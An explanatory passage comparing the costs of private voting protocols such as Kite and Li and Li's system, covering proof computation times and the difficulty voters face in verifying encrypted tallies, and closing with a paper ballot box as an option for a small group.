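Private voting usually takes more time or money than open voting. Voters may have to come back to open their ballots, or pay fees like Cicada's. In Kite, delegating voting power takes between 7 and 167 seconds of computing on an ordinary machine, because the voter has to prove that a list of encrypted numbers is valid. A longer list hides the chosen delegate among more people but takes longer to prove. Voters can keep the same delegate for many votes, so they don't have to repeat the proof each time.

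Permanently hiding the totals takes more computation. Li and Li's system took 28.5 minutes to process a vote with 1,024 voters, mostly to create the proofs for the ballots. That delay would hardly matter in a week-long vote, but it is a lot of computing for one yes-or-no answer.

An encrypted count is harder to check than an open one. When votes are posted openly on a noticeboard, anyone can add them up, and a voter who finds their vote in the wrong column can complain while there is still time to fix it. With an encrypted count, voters can check that their encrypted ballots are on the board, but they need software to check the total. An outsider can repeat Li and Li's encrypted count in 115 seconds, but most voters could not tell whether the program was sound and would have to rely on experts who could.

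Dery and colleagues list the need to convince the public and legislators among their protocol's limitations, and call for a large user study. The protocol is meant to make people confident enough to vote truthfully, which it can do only if they believe it works. A group that can meet in person may not need cryptography. The thirty households could put paper ballots in a locked box, open it together on Sunday evening and count the votes aloud.
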